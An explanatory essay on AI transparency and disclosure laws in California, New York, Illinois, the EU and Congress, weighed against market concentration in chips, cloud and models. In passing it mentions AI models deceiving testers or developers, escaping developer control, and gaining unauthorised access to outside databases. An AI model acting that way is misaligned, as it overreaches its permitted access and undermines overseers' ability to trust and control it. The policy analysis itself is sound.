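# Transparency and explanation requirements for opaque AI systems as a response to corporate concentration

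## Opaque systems, concentrated markets and the kinds of transparency

Transparency requirements for artificial intelligence legally oblige a company to reveal how it built or tested an AI system, or why the system reached a particular decision about someone. They cover decision systems, such as the software a bank uses to score loan applicants, and foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses, including chatbots. A small number of companies build the most capable foundation models. Outsiders can see little of how those models work, and the companies' own engineers only partly understand them. Supporters of transparency rules hope to make such companies answerable without breaking them up or dictating what they build. Critics doubt that the rules work, and some expect them to burden small firms more than large ones.

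### Why AI systems are opaque

A system is opaque when outsiders, or even its maker, cannot see or follow how it works. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), traced opacity to three sources: companies keep their systems secret, most outsiders lack the technical training to read them, and models that learn from data can be too complex even for experts to follow.

Secrecy can make even a simple program opaque, and a law can remove that secrecy by ordering disclosure. New York City assigns children to schools with a matching algorithm that combines priority rules and random numbers, a method any statistician could understand. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, recount that officials nonetheless withhold the details from parents on the grounds that disclosure would expose trade secrets and let families game the lottery. Müller (2025),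 in *Deep opacity in AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases like this, in which the institution could find out its reasons and give them but chooses not to.

Lack of training is harder to address by law. Legislation won't make the public able to read code, but it can require a plain-language summary, or disclosure of the technical material to a regulator or auditor with the staff to use it.

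Complexity is the stubborn one, and a small example shows why. Suppose a lender scores applicants with a formula that somebody wrote by hand:

score = 2 × (years in current job) − 3 × (missed payments)

Anyone can read the rule. A missed payment costs three points, for every applicant. A neural network, the type of program behind today's foundation models, handles the same two facts differently. It feeds them into a row of intermediate units. Each unit multiplies every input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is positive or passes on zero if it is not. The score is then a weighted sum of whatever the units pass on. In symbols, with inputs x and weights w and v:

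hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ), and score = Σⱼ vⱼhⱼ

Units switch on and off as the inputs change, so the effect of a missed payment now depends on how long the applicant has held the job, and no single number in the program gives that effect. With three units, a patient reader could still work out every case. But a foundation model has billions of weights in many successive layers, and its inputs are fragments of words.

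Nobody chose those weights, either. Training a language model starts from random numbers. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the real continuation and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model predicts well. Each ability depends on many weights, each of which also contributes to many other abilities. Someone who opens the file will find a very long list of numbers and nothing that corresponds to a rule about loans, medicine or anything else. If a company published the file, most readers would learn nothing from it about how the model works. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model computes its outputs from what happens inside it, can recover parts of the computation.

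The law can still exert some control over complexity. Cofone and Strandburg point out that the organisation making the decisions also picks the algorithm, and so controls how inscrutable it is. A simpler model often performs almost as well, and a legislature could require one where the stakes are high. But the studies they cite for this cover tasks such as fraud detection. No short formula can hold a conversation or write software, so the option is of little use for chatbots.

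Cofone and Strandburg also conclude, more broadly, that companies and commentators exaggerate technical opacity as an obstacle to useful disclosure. Even when nobody can read a model, a company can disclose what it built the model to do, where the training data came from, and how often the model errs and for which groups of people. Publishing error rates would not help rivals copy the model or applicants game it. Their conclusion seems right for judging a system's general record, but such disclosure helps less when one person wants to know why the bank refused her. Müller is more pessimistic. He argues that some opacity is "deep", meaning that no expert could remove it even with the best efforts in design. He says analysts of very large data sets often cannot know what the data might reveal about a person, and so cannot honestly guarantee anonymity.

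### How concentrated the markets are

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A market split 50, 30 and 20 percent among three firms scores 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines treat markets that score above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

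*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies), covers the whole AI supply chain, from chips through cloud computing, data and foundation models to the applications people use. Market conditions differ a great deal between these layers.

Concentration is most extreme in chips. In 2023, Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation. That share alone adds 8,100 to the index. Gambacorta and Shreeti, in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, attribute much of this to Nvidia's early start and to CUDA, the software platform bundled with its chips. Programmers have built their work around CUDA, which makes it hard to switch to other chips.

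In cloud computing, the renting out of processing power and storage, the three largest providers held 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports a slightly lower figure from Synergy Research Group, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google taking 67% of a $143 billion market in the spring quarter of 2026, although the two percentages may not cover quite the same market. Even if the three split that 67% equally, they would add almost 1,500 to the index, and Amazon's lead makes the true figure higher. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in the following quarter Google's share was up three points on the year and Amazon's was down three, while SpaceX and the AI developer Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time.

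The market for foundation models looks much more competitive. By the OECD's count, the number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47 between January 2024 and April 2026, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also reports that eight developers now offer the best available performance at a given price, whereas two did three years ago, and that a developer typically keeps its place for only a few months. The OECD still calls this market "highly oligopolistic" because entry costs so much. Data on market shares are too hard to obtain for a Herfindahl index to settle the question, so opacity hinders the measurement of concentration itself.

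There is less evidence on applications. Gambacorta and Shreeti report that ChatGPT had 60% of the chatbot market in 2024, which would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 3,600 or more, but the market changes quickly and this two-year-old figure may be out of date.

The OECD sees real competition among models today, but also structural risks across the chain that it describes as "real, persistent and expected to intensify". One reason is the scale of spending. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 stood at $660 billion. Another reason is selective access. The OECD cites Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models only to chosen companies. Anthropic did this for cybersecurity reasons, but it may still have given those companies an advantage over their rivals.

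An index calculated market by market will also miss the spread of single firms across several layers. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, used a language model to classify the business descriptions in US companies' annual filings. In the early 2000s, the listed American AI giants worked in an average of two of the five layers. By 2020–24 the average was three to four, and the same companies accounted for nearly 70% of investment deals involving AI model developers. Forty-seven developers are less independent than they look if most of them rent from the same clouds and train on the same chips, a point that Marciniak (2026) also makes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. The common claim that a few companies control AI is therefore well founded for chips and cloud services, but it is currently an open question for models.

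### How secrecy and market power support each other

The best-known argument linking opacity to concentration comes from *The Black Box Society* by the law professor Frank Pasquale (2015), which covers credit scoring, search engines and finance. Pasquale describes three ways firms keep information from outsiders. Real secrecy uses locks and passwords. Legal secrecy relies on confidentiality duties that courts will enforce. Obfuscation buries the answer, as when a firm responds to an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. He calls the result opacity and defines it as "remediable incomprehensibility". This definition is narrower and more hopeful than Burrell's because it assumes that someone could fix the problem.

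Pasquale argued that secrecy and profit reinforce each other. A prediction about who will repay a loan or click on an advertisement is worth money only while competitors lack it, and it stays exclusive only because the state punishes people who leak it. The secrecy that protects the business also conceals abuse. Google owns YouTube, and if YouTube keeps appearing above other video sites in Google's results, nobody outside can tell whether the ranking reflects quality or self-interest, so a rival with a complaint has little evidence to show a regulator. Companies then spend the profits on lawyers, lobbying and commissioned studies that keep scrutiny away. Penalties are tiny relative to revenue. A $22.5 million fine that the US Federal Trade Commission advertised as a record equalled about four hours of Google's revenue. Pasquale thought voters do not press politicians for heavier fines because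 people cannot get angry about practices they are unable to understand.

Cofone and Strandburg explain why the secrecy can last so long. Trade secret law allows competitors to buy a product and take it apart, which in most industries limits how long a firm can keep a secret. Competitors can't buy a scoring system and do the same. Its individual decisions are scattered among thousands of people who do not know one another, and often only the firm that runs it has the data needed to build a competing system.

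Pasquale's argument that secrecy protects market position only partly fits foundation models. Anyone can buy access to a chatbot and probe it, even if ChatGPT's terms of use forbid many forms of reverse engineering. The lead in model quality and price also changes hands every few months, which should not happen if secrecy protected market position as strongly as he supposed. The strongest positions in the supply chain, Nvidia's and the cloud providers', rest on capital costs, bundled software and the expense of switching, none of which would change if developers published their models' test results.

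The other half of the circle, the power to refuse scrutiny, is more convincing. Marciniak does not regard concentration in itself as a rights violation, but he sees the greatest danger where people need a service, cannot easily replace its provider, cannot see how it makes decisions and have no effective way to get them reviewed. Someone who depends on one provider cannot easily leave when it explains nothing, as a customer with ten alternatives could, and may need the law's help to get an explanation.

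### Five duties, by who receives the information

Transparency proposals differ in what companies would have to reveal, but who receives the information matters at least as much, because the same document can help a regulator, a competitor and someone trying to cheat the system.

| Duty | Recipient | What the recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone | Documents such as a system card, in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards |
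| Filing | A government regulator | Reports, often confidential, such as an assessment of an algorithm's likely effects |
| Audit | An outside examiner | Enough access to judge a system or company against a stated standard |
| Researcher access | Academics and public-interest groups | Data, or use of the model, to study questions of their own choosing |
| Reasons | The person affected | An account of why the system reached its decision |

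Lawyers would call publication and filing disclosure duties, and the giving of reasons an explanation duty.

Cofone and Strandburg treat publication as the ideal because, in their view, decision-makers ultimately answer to the public. But publication also gives information to competitors and would-be cheats. A company can often avoid this problem by publishing only some of the information. They suggest that if Amazon had a perfect model for identifying good engineers, it would want to keep the model's inner workings from Google but could reveal its data sources without much harm.

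A regulator can ask for material that no company would willingly publish, and can hire people who understand it. Everyone else then has to trust the regulator, and a persistent worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body meant to govern it. Courts sometimes see similar material under protective orders, but only after someone sues.

What an audit can find depends largely on the auditor's access to the model. Black-box access lets an auditor only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal numbers and run any test on them. Either way, the auditor can publish a conclusion without revealing the company's secrets. But auditors have their own interests, especially when the company they are auditing pays them, so the public has to judge the auditor's honesty as well as the company's.

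Researchers are useful because they ask questions that neither the company nor the regulator thought of. But permission to study a system may not be enough. Marciniak observes that universities without industrial-scale computing cannot reproduce or challenge what companies say about their most advanced systems, and a provider's terms of service may restrict research.

The duty to give reasons applies to individual decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, contains a version of this duty, though scholars dispute how far it goes. Müller argues that a person who asks why a bank turned her down cares more about whether the grounds were fair than about what caused the decision. The bank can answer her in a sentence if it used a hand-written formula, but it may not know the answer if it used a large neural network.

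## The case for making developers publish their tests, risks and safety plans

The simplest argument for publication is that legislators cannot write sensible rules for systems they know almost nothing about. In September 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made this argument to the leaders of the US Senate in a letter it signed with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. The signatories complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency*, an opinion article, similarly argues that political leaders can hardly choose among the growing number of plans for governing AI, such as a global agency modelled on the one for atomic energy, while they know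 so little about the technology.

Supporters add that the companies hold nearly all the evidence. A developer has its model for months before customers do. Its staff run the safety tests, read the logs when something goes wrong, and use versions that the company may never sell. Outsiders can test a model only after its release, and they learn nothing about the versions kept inside the company. A government can try to reproduce the evidence at great expense, wait for an accident, or take the much cheaper course of requiring the company to hand it over.

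Large developers already publish some of this information. California's legislators acknowledged this when they passed a law on the subject in 2025, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". Voluntary publication also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. If a company admits that its model deceived its testers, rivals can use the admission to promote their own models, even if those models do the same and the rivals haven't disclosed it. Requiring every developer to report reduces this disadvantage and lets readers compare companies' results.

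Publication also leaves companies freer than licensing would. Under a licensing system, officials decide before release whether a model is safe enough. If they set the standard badly, they keep useful products off the market or approve dangerous ones, and the mistake affects every company. Under a publication rule, a company can release its model on the day it posts the report. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares three state laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes California as choosing disclosure over direct control and limits on capability, in the hope of building up the information that later policy will need.

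The groups behind the Senate letter are among the strongest supporters of disclosure, but they expect transparency to keep falling short unless Congress adds binding safety standards.

### "Trust but verify"

California turned to disclosure rules after a more ambitious bill failed. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to make it possible to shut their models down completely, among other duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing, and his veto led to an expert working group. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed a similar shift in several states, where new bills focused less on liability for harm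 and more on transparency.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the same think tank on how to carry the policy out, explains the reasoning more fully. It begins with what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a law written today may entrench the wrong remedy, but waiting for certainty may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes that companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own methods for managing risk and disclose them along with the evidence behind them. Government bodies would check the companies' claims, and legislators would use the accumulated record to write better rules.

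On this view, a disclosure law is partly a way to gather information. It could be worth having even if it prevented no accidents directly, as long as that information improved the next law.

California has so far relied more on trusting developers than on checking what they say. Its law protects employees who report dangers, punishes false statements and sends some reports to a state office, but it creates no power to inspect models or test them independently. Singer and colleagues accept that the state must improve its ability to evaluate AI systems and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. LaRoche (2026) also points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents, but not to investigate them in any particular way or keep the evidence.

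The Carnegie project also shows how small the pool of experts is. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of its writing group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, works at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California office that receives the companies' reports. All three worked on the Carnegie report before they moved. A state that hopes to verify what companies tell it will be competing with them for the same few experts.

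### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A leading supercomputer, running at roughly a billion billion operations a second, would need just over three years to do that many. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

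A large developer must publish a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, lists ten subjects the plan must cover. For example, the company must explain how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it uses outside testers, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. It must review the plan every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

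All of this concerns catastrophic risk, narrowly defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, bad medical advice and unfair treatment of competitors.

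Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model, on or before the day of release. A smaller frontier developer's report needs to include only a way to contact the company, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the law.

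Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, which they couldn't under ordinary secrecy, but they can't judge whether a claimed trade secret is real.

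The public never sees some of the most revealing material. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law because releasing them might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with the names removed.

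The definition of an incident is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured. The only other incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues report that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A company would probably not have to report such a break-in if it hurt nobody and the model did not deceive its developer.

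Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing or false documents and a company's failure to follow its own framework. The framework rule is clever because it makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable without officials having to write them. But it also encourages companies to make vague promises, because those are harder to break.

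The fine is open to Pasquale's complaint about penalties that amount to a few hours of a company's revenue. A fine of $1 million is about 18 hours of revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold and 26 minutes for one with $20 billion in annual revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily revised version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The revision brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the revision adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

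The two laws now share most of their wording, including the permitted redactions, but they differ in some important ways. The text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe its framework "in detail", a phrase that is missing from California's SB 53 and is aimed at the vagueness SB 53 rewards. The developer must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will run the system, and the large developers will pay its running costs. The office can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, whereas in California the legislature would have to pass another law.

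New York also requires large developers to disclose their owners. To operate a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with the office every two years. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The office will publish the names of the companies that have filed, but the Act doesn't make clear whether their ownership lists will also become public. Those lists could be informative, because a cloud provider may own part of a developer that rents its computers.

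Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Its definition of catastrophic risk begins with the same words as California's. Large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports and file a disclosure statement with the state (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). They must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours, and regularly send the agency summaries of the risks from internal use (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires yearly independent audits.

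Illinois's disclosure statement and whistleblower protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit requirements on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere. If so, developers will have to follow the strictest version of each duty, and a company that must alert New York within 72 hours will gain little from California's 15-day deadline.

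CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. But the states have borrowed heavily from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the idea than three independent inquiries would be.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers more companies than the American laws but requires less public disclosure. Its duties for general-purpose models, the Act's term for foundation models, have applied since 2 August 2025, whatever the developer's revenue. Article 53 requires a developer to keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested a model, and to give it to the AI Office, a branch of the European Commission, on request. The developer must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. The public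 gets only a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models don't have to provide the technical documentation or the information for businesses, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

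A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out how to comply and supplies a standard form for the documentation. For models with systemic risk, signatories write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model. They publish summaries of these documents only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information. They have between two and fifteen days to file a first incident report, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

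The 2026 amendments changed other parts of the Act more than the duties on general-purpose models. The EU signed the amendments on 8 July and published them on 24 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring or border control software, to December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028. A SAIG timeline drawn up before the final vote shows the duties on general-purpose models outside the amendments and on their original schedule. Under that schedule, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, six hundred times California's limit for a single violation.

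The amendments do give the AI Office a larger enforcement role, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the main changes. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office alone now oversees a product when the same company makes both the product and the model it is built on. That suits a market where the same firms work in several layers, because one regulator can read the documentation for the model and the product together.

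### Proposals in Congress

No federal law yet imposes comparable duties. The most detailed proposal is H.R. 8094, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs introduced in March. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules, which would apply 90 days later.

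A company would fall under the bill if it offered a foundation model that met any one of four tests:

- The model performs well, or with easy changes could perform well, at tasks that pose a significant risk to security, the economy, consumers, civil rights or public health.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users, including people who reach it through another company's product.
- Users download it more than 10 million times a month.
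- Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

These tests would reach companies that the states miss. A cheaply trained model with 10 million users raises questions for consumers even if it could never help build a weapon. But the test based on risky tasks has no numerical threshold, so a small developer might not know whether it was covered. The bill eases this problem by requiring the FTC to give 14 days' notice before taking enforcement action and by giving small and new businesses a three-month grace period.

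The FTC's rules would have to cover eight kinds of information. Three concern data: its sources and collection, its size and composition, and how the company governs it. The other five are the model's purposes, limits and version history; the languages it supports; how closely it follows federal risk guidance or a company's own specification of how it should behave; its results on standard tests; and the computing power it uses. The test results would cover the model's precautions in twelve sensitive areas, including weapons, elections, health, lending and hiring.

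Companies would publish some of this on their own websites, and the FTC would display similar information in one central place in a machine-readable format. That would make comparisons much easier than when each firm designs its own system card. A company building on another's model would link to the original disclosures and report only its own significant changes. Companies could redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law. Unlike the state laws, the bill does not list trade secrets as a reason for redaction, although the FTC could keep some sensitive submissions off the public page.

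The bill would exempt "fully open-source" models, apparently on the assumption that anyone can examine them, but it never defines the phrase. Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data. If the FTC exempted those models too, the public could know less about how a company trained a freely downloadable model than about how it trained a closed one.

Breaking the rules would count as an unfair or deceptive practice under existing law, and Alston & Bird notes that the bill creates no new penalties. Relying on the FTC also carries a political risk. Neil Chilson, the agency's former chief technologist, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* that companies might welcome a federal standard but distrust the agency's rulemaking while critics accuse it of politicisation.

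The Senate also has a bipartisan bill, from Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 24 September 2026). In a letter to AI companies about their public reports, released by the Office of Senator Britt, the same four senators called system cards the "closest equivalent to nutrition labels" for AI. This comparison is too favorable to system cards, because a food label follows a fixed format and reports quantities that any laboratory can measure, while a developer still chooses most of what goes into a system card and how to test for it.

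Most of these rules barely touch the use of AI to build more AI, which a proposal from October 2026 addresses. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported in September that two leading laboratories had disclosed, in the same week, how far their systems were helping to create the next generation, but the labs chose what to reveal. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by Americans for Responsible Innovation to make such disclosures compulsory and give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in development. The timing mattered because a federal task force under Jay Clayton was then working out the government's relationship with developers. Singer and colleagues also think California has yet to address fully automated AI research. The quarterly summaries that companies send to the state cover catastrophic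 risk from internal use, but a company could speed up its research enormously without having to tell the public.

### One company under each set of rules

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) names OpenAI among the companies the Illinois law is meant to cover. Suppose OpenAI follows the EU code and, in February 2028, releases a new flagship model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By then, all the duties above that are already law will apply.

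| Rules | What the public would see | What only officials or business customers would see |
|---|---|---|
| California | Safety framework; system card summarising catastrophic-risk tests and results | Summaries of internal-use risks; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York | The same documents, with the framework "in detail" | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; ownership statement, unless the office publishes it |
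| Illinois | Safety framework and transparency report | Internal-use summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement |
| European Union | Training-data summary; summaries of the framework and model report where necessary | Full model report; technical documentation on request; information for businesses building on the model; serious-incident reports |
| H.R. 8094, if enacted | Eight kinds of information, on OpenAI's site and the FTC's | Material too sensitive to publish |

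One good system card could meet most of the public disclosure duties, so each additional law adds less work for the company than one might expect from the length of the table.

If OpenAI's tests show that the model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, California and New York law require the company to publish a summary of that result and describe the safeguards it applied. It may black out the dangerous details. The AI Office in Brussels would get a fuller account.

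If the tests show instead that the model gives worse medical advice to people over 65, the state laws don't require publication, because the harm doesn't meet their definition of catastrophic. H.R. 8094 would probably require some disclosure, since its list of sensitive areas includes health questions and older people. If OpenAI gave one business customer the model six months before that customer's competitors, none of these rules would clearly require it to tell the public.

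## The case for disclosing training data

The safety laws in California, New York and Illinois concern what a model can do, but writers, musicians and publishers care more about what it was trained on. A songwriter who suspects that a company trained a music generator on her recordings can ask for a licence fee, ask the company to stop, or sue. First she has to know that the company used them, and usually only the company knows. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that many respondents to a British consultation on AI and copyright said copyright owners cannot enforce their rights effectively without disclosure duties.

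Privacy advocates similarly argue that people cannot object to a company's use of their personal data, or choose a product that avoids it, if they don't know about it. The California Labor Federation argued that workers should know what data was used to build any AI system that might be used to evaluate their performance or job applications.

Training data can also be a source of market power. Developers collect much of the same material from the public web, so data that only one of them may use can set its model apart. Shen, Liu and colleagues note in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) that exclusive-access deals have begun to appear, and suggest that more openness about such contracts could help new companies enter the market. Even with DeepSeek's R1 model, which is free to download, outsiders know little about which data made it so good at mathematics and coding. But learning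 of an exclusive contract doesn't give a rival the data, so the information would be most useful to a competition authority deciding whether to act.

### California's AB 2013

California enacted its training-data law, AB 2013, in September 2024, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The main duty, in section 3111 of the California Civil Code, covers generative AI systems (those that produce text, images, sound or video) released since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, free or paid. Unlike SB 53, the section has no revenue or computing-power threshold, so it covers a two-person startup as well as Google. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a company that substantially modifies someone else's system also counts as a developer.

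Before each release or substantial modification, the developer must post documentation on its website, including a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary must cover twelve items:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose.
3. The number of data points, which the developer may give as a general range.
4. The types of data points, meaning the labels if the data have labels and their general characteristics if not.
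5. Whether any of the data are under copyright, trademark or patent, or all are in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, which describes groups of consumers.
9. Whether the developer cleaned or otherwise changed the data, and why.
10. When the data were collected, and whether collection continues.
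11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, such as text written by another model.

The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

Several items require developers to disclose very little. Copyright protects a work from the moment someone creates it, so any developer that has copied large parts of the web will answer yes to the fifth item, and an individual author will learn almost nothing from that answer. Under the sixth, developers must say whether they licensed a dataset, but not whether the licence was exclusive.

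The bill was originally stronger. Shen and colleagues trace its progress from January 2024, when supporters presented it mainly as consumer protection. The Assembly's privacy committee argued that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data lay behind a product. Opponents said the bill was technically hard to follow, defined its terms vaguely, protected trade secrets too weakly and should cover only high-risk systems. Legislators responded by replacing "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary", allowing ranges in place of exact numbers, limiting the bill to generative AI and adding exemptions. These changes addressed some reasonable complaints but also removed much of the detail a copyright owner would need.

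The largest developers' disclosures under the law vary widely in detail. OpenAI says in a short document that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. In an equally brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to Gemini, Google acknowledges that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued to block the law on trade-secret and free-speech grounds.

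### The EU's standard form

The EU gives developers a form for the public summary of training data that the AI Act requires. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the form as a "common minimal baseline" for that summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains its three parts. The first identifies the developer, the model and the broad kinds of data, such as text or images. The second divides the sources into public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites, users' data, synthetic data and other sources. The third covers how the developer dealt with limits on text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of works) and how it removed illegal content.

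AB 2013 does not prescribe such a format, so its summaries are harder to compare. But the AI Act's preamble says that summaries under the Act should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", so an author who reads one will find descriptions of sources, not a list of books.

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for the training data summaries that developers must publish. The duty already applied to new models, though developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The researchers found four summaries, all from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft for its Phi-4 model, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored all five documents against 242 criteria. Apertus, a Swiss public project, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored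 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

The AI Office could not yet punish anyone when Blankvoort and colleagues searched, so their count shows how large companies behaved without the threat of fines. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the office's new powers would cover the summaries. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

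### What a novelist could find out

Shen and colleagues divide data disclosure into two levels. At the first level, a developer describes its data. It may describe what the datasets contain and how it processed them (1a), or the supply chain behind them, including who collected the data, under what licence, with whose consent, and what the workers were paid (1b). At the second level, the developer gives access to the data. It may answer questions about whether a particular item is in the dataset, called membership queries (2a), or it may open part of the data (2b) or all of it (2c). AB 2013 and the EU form cover only the first level.

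Suppose a novelist published a book in March 2024 and wants to know whether a company trained its chatbot on it.

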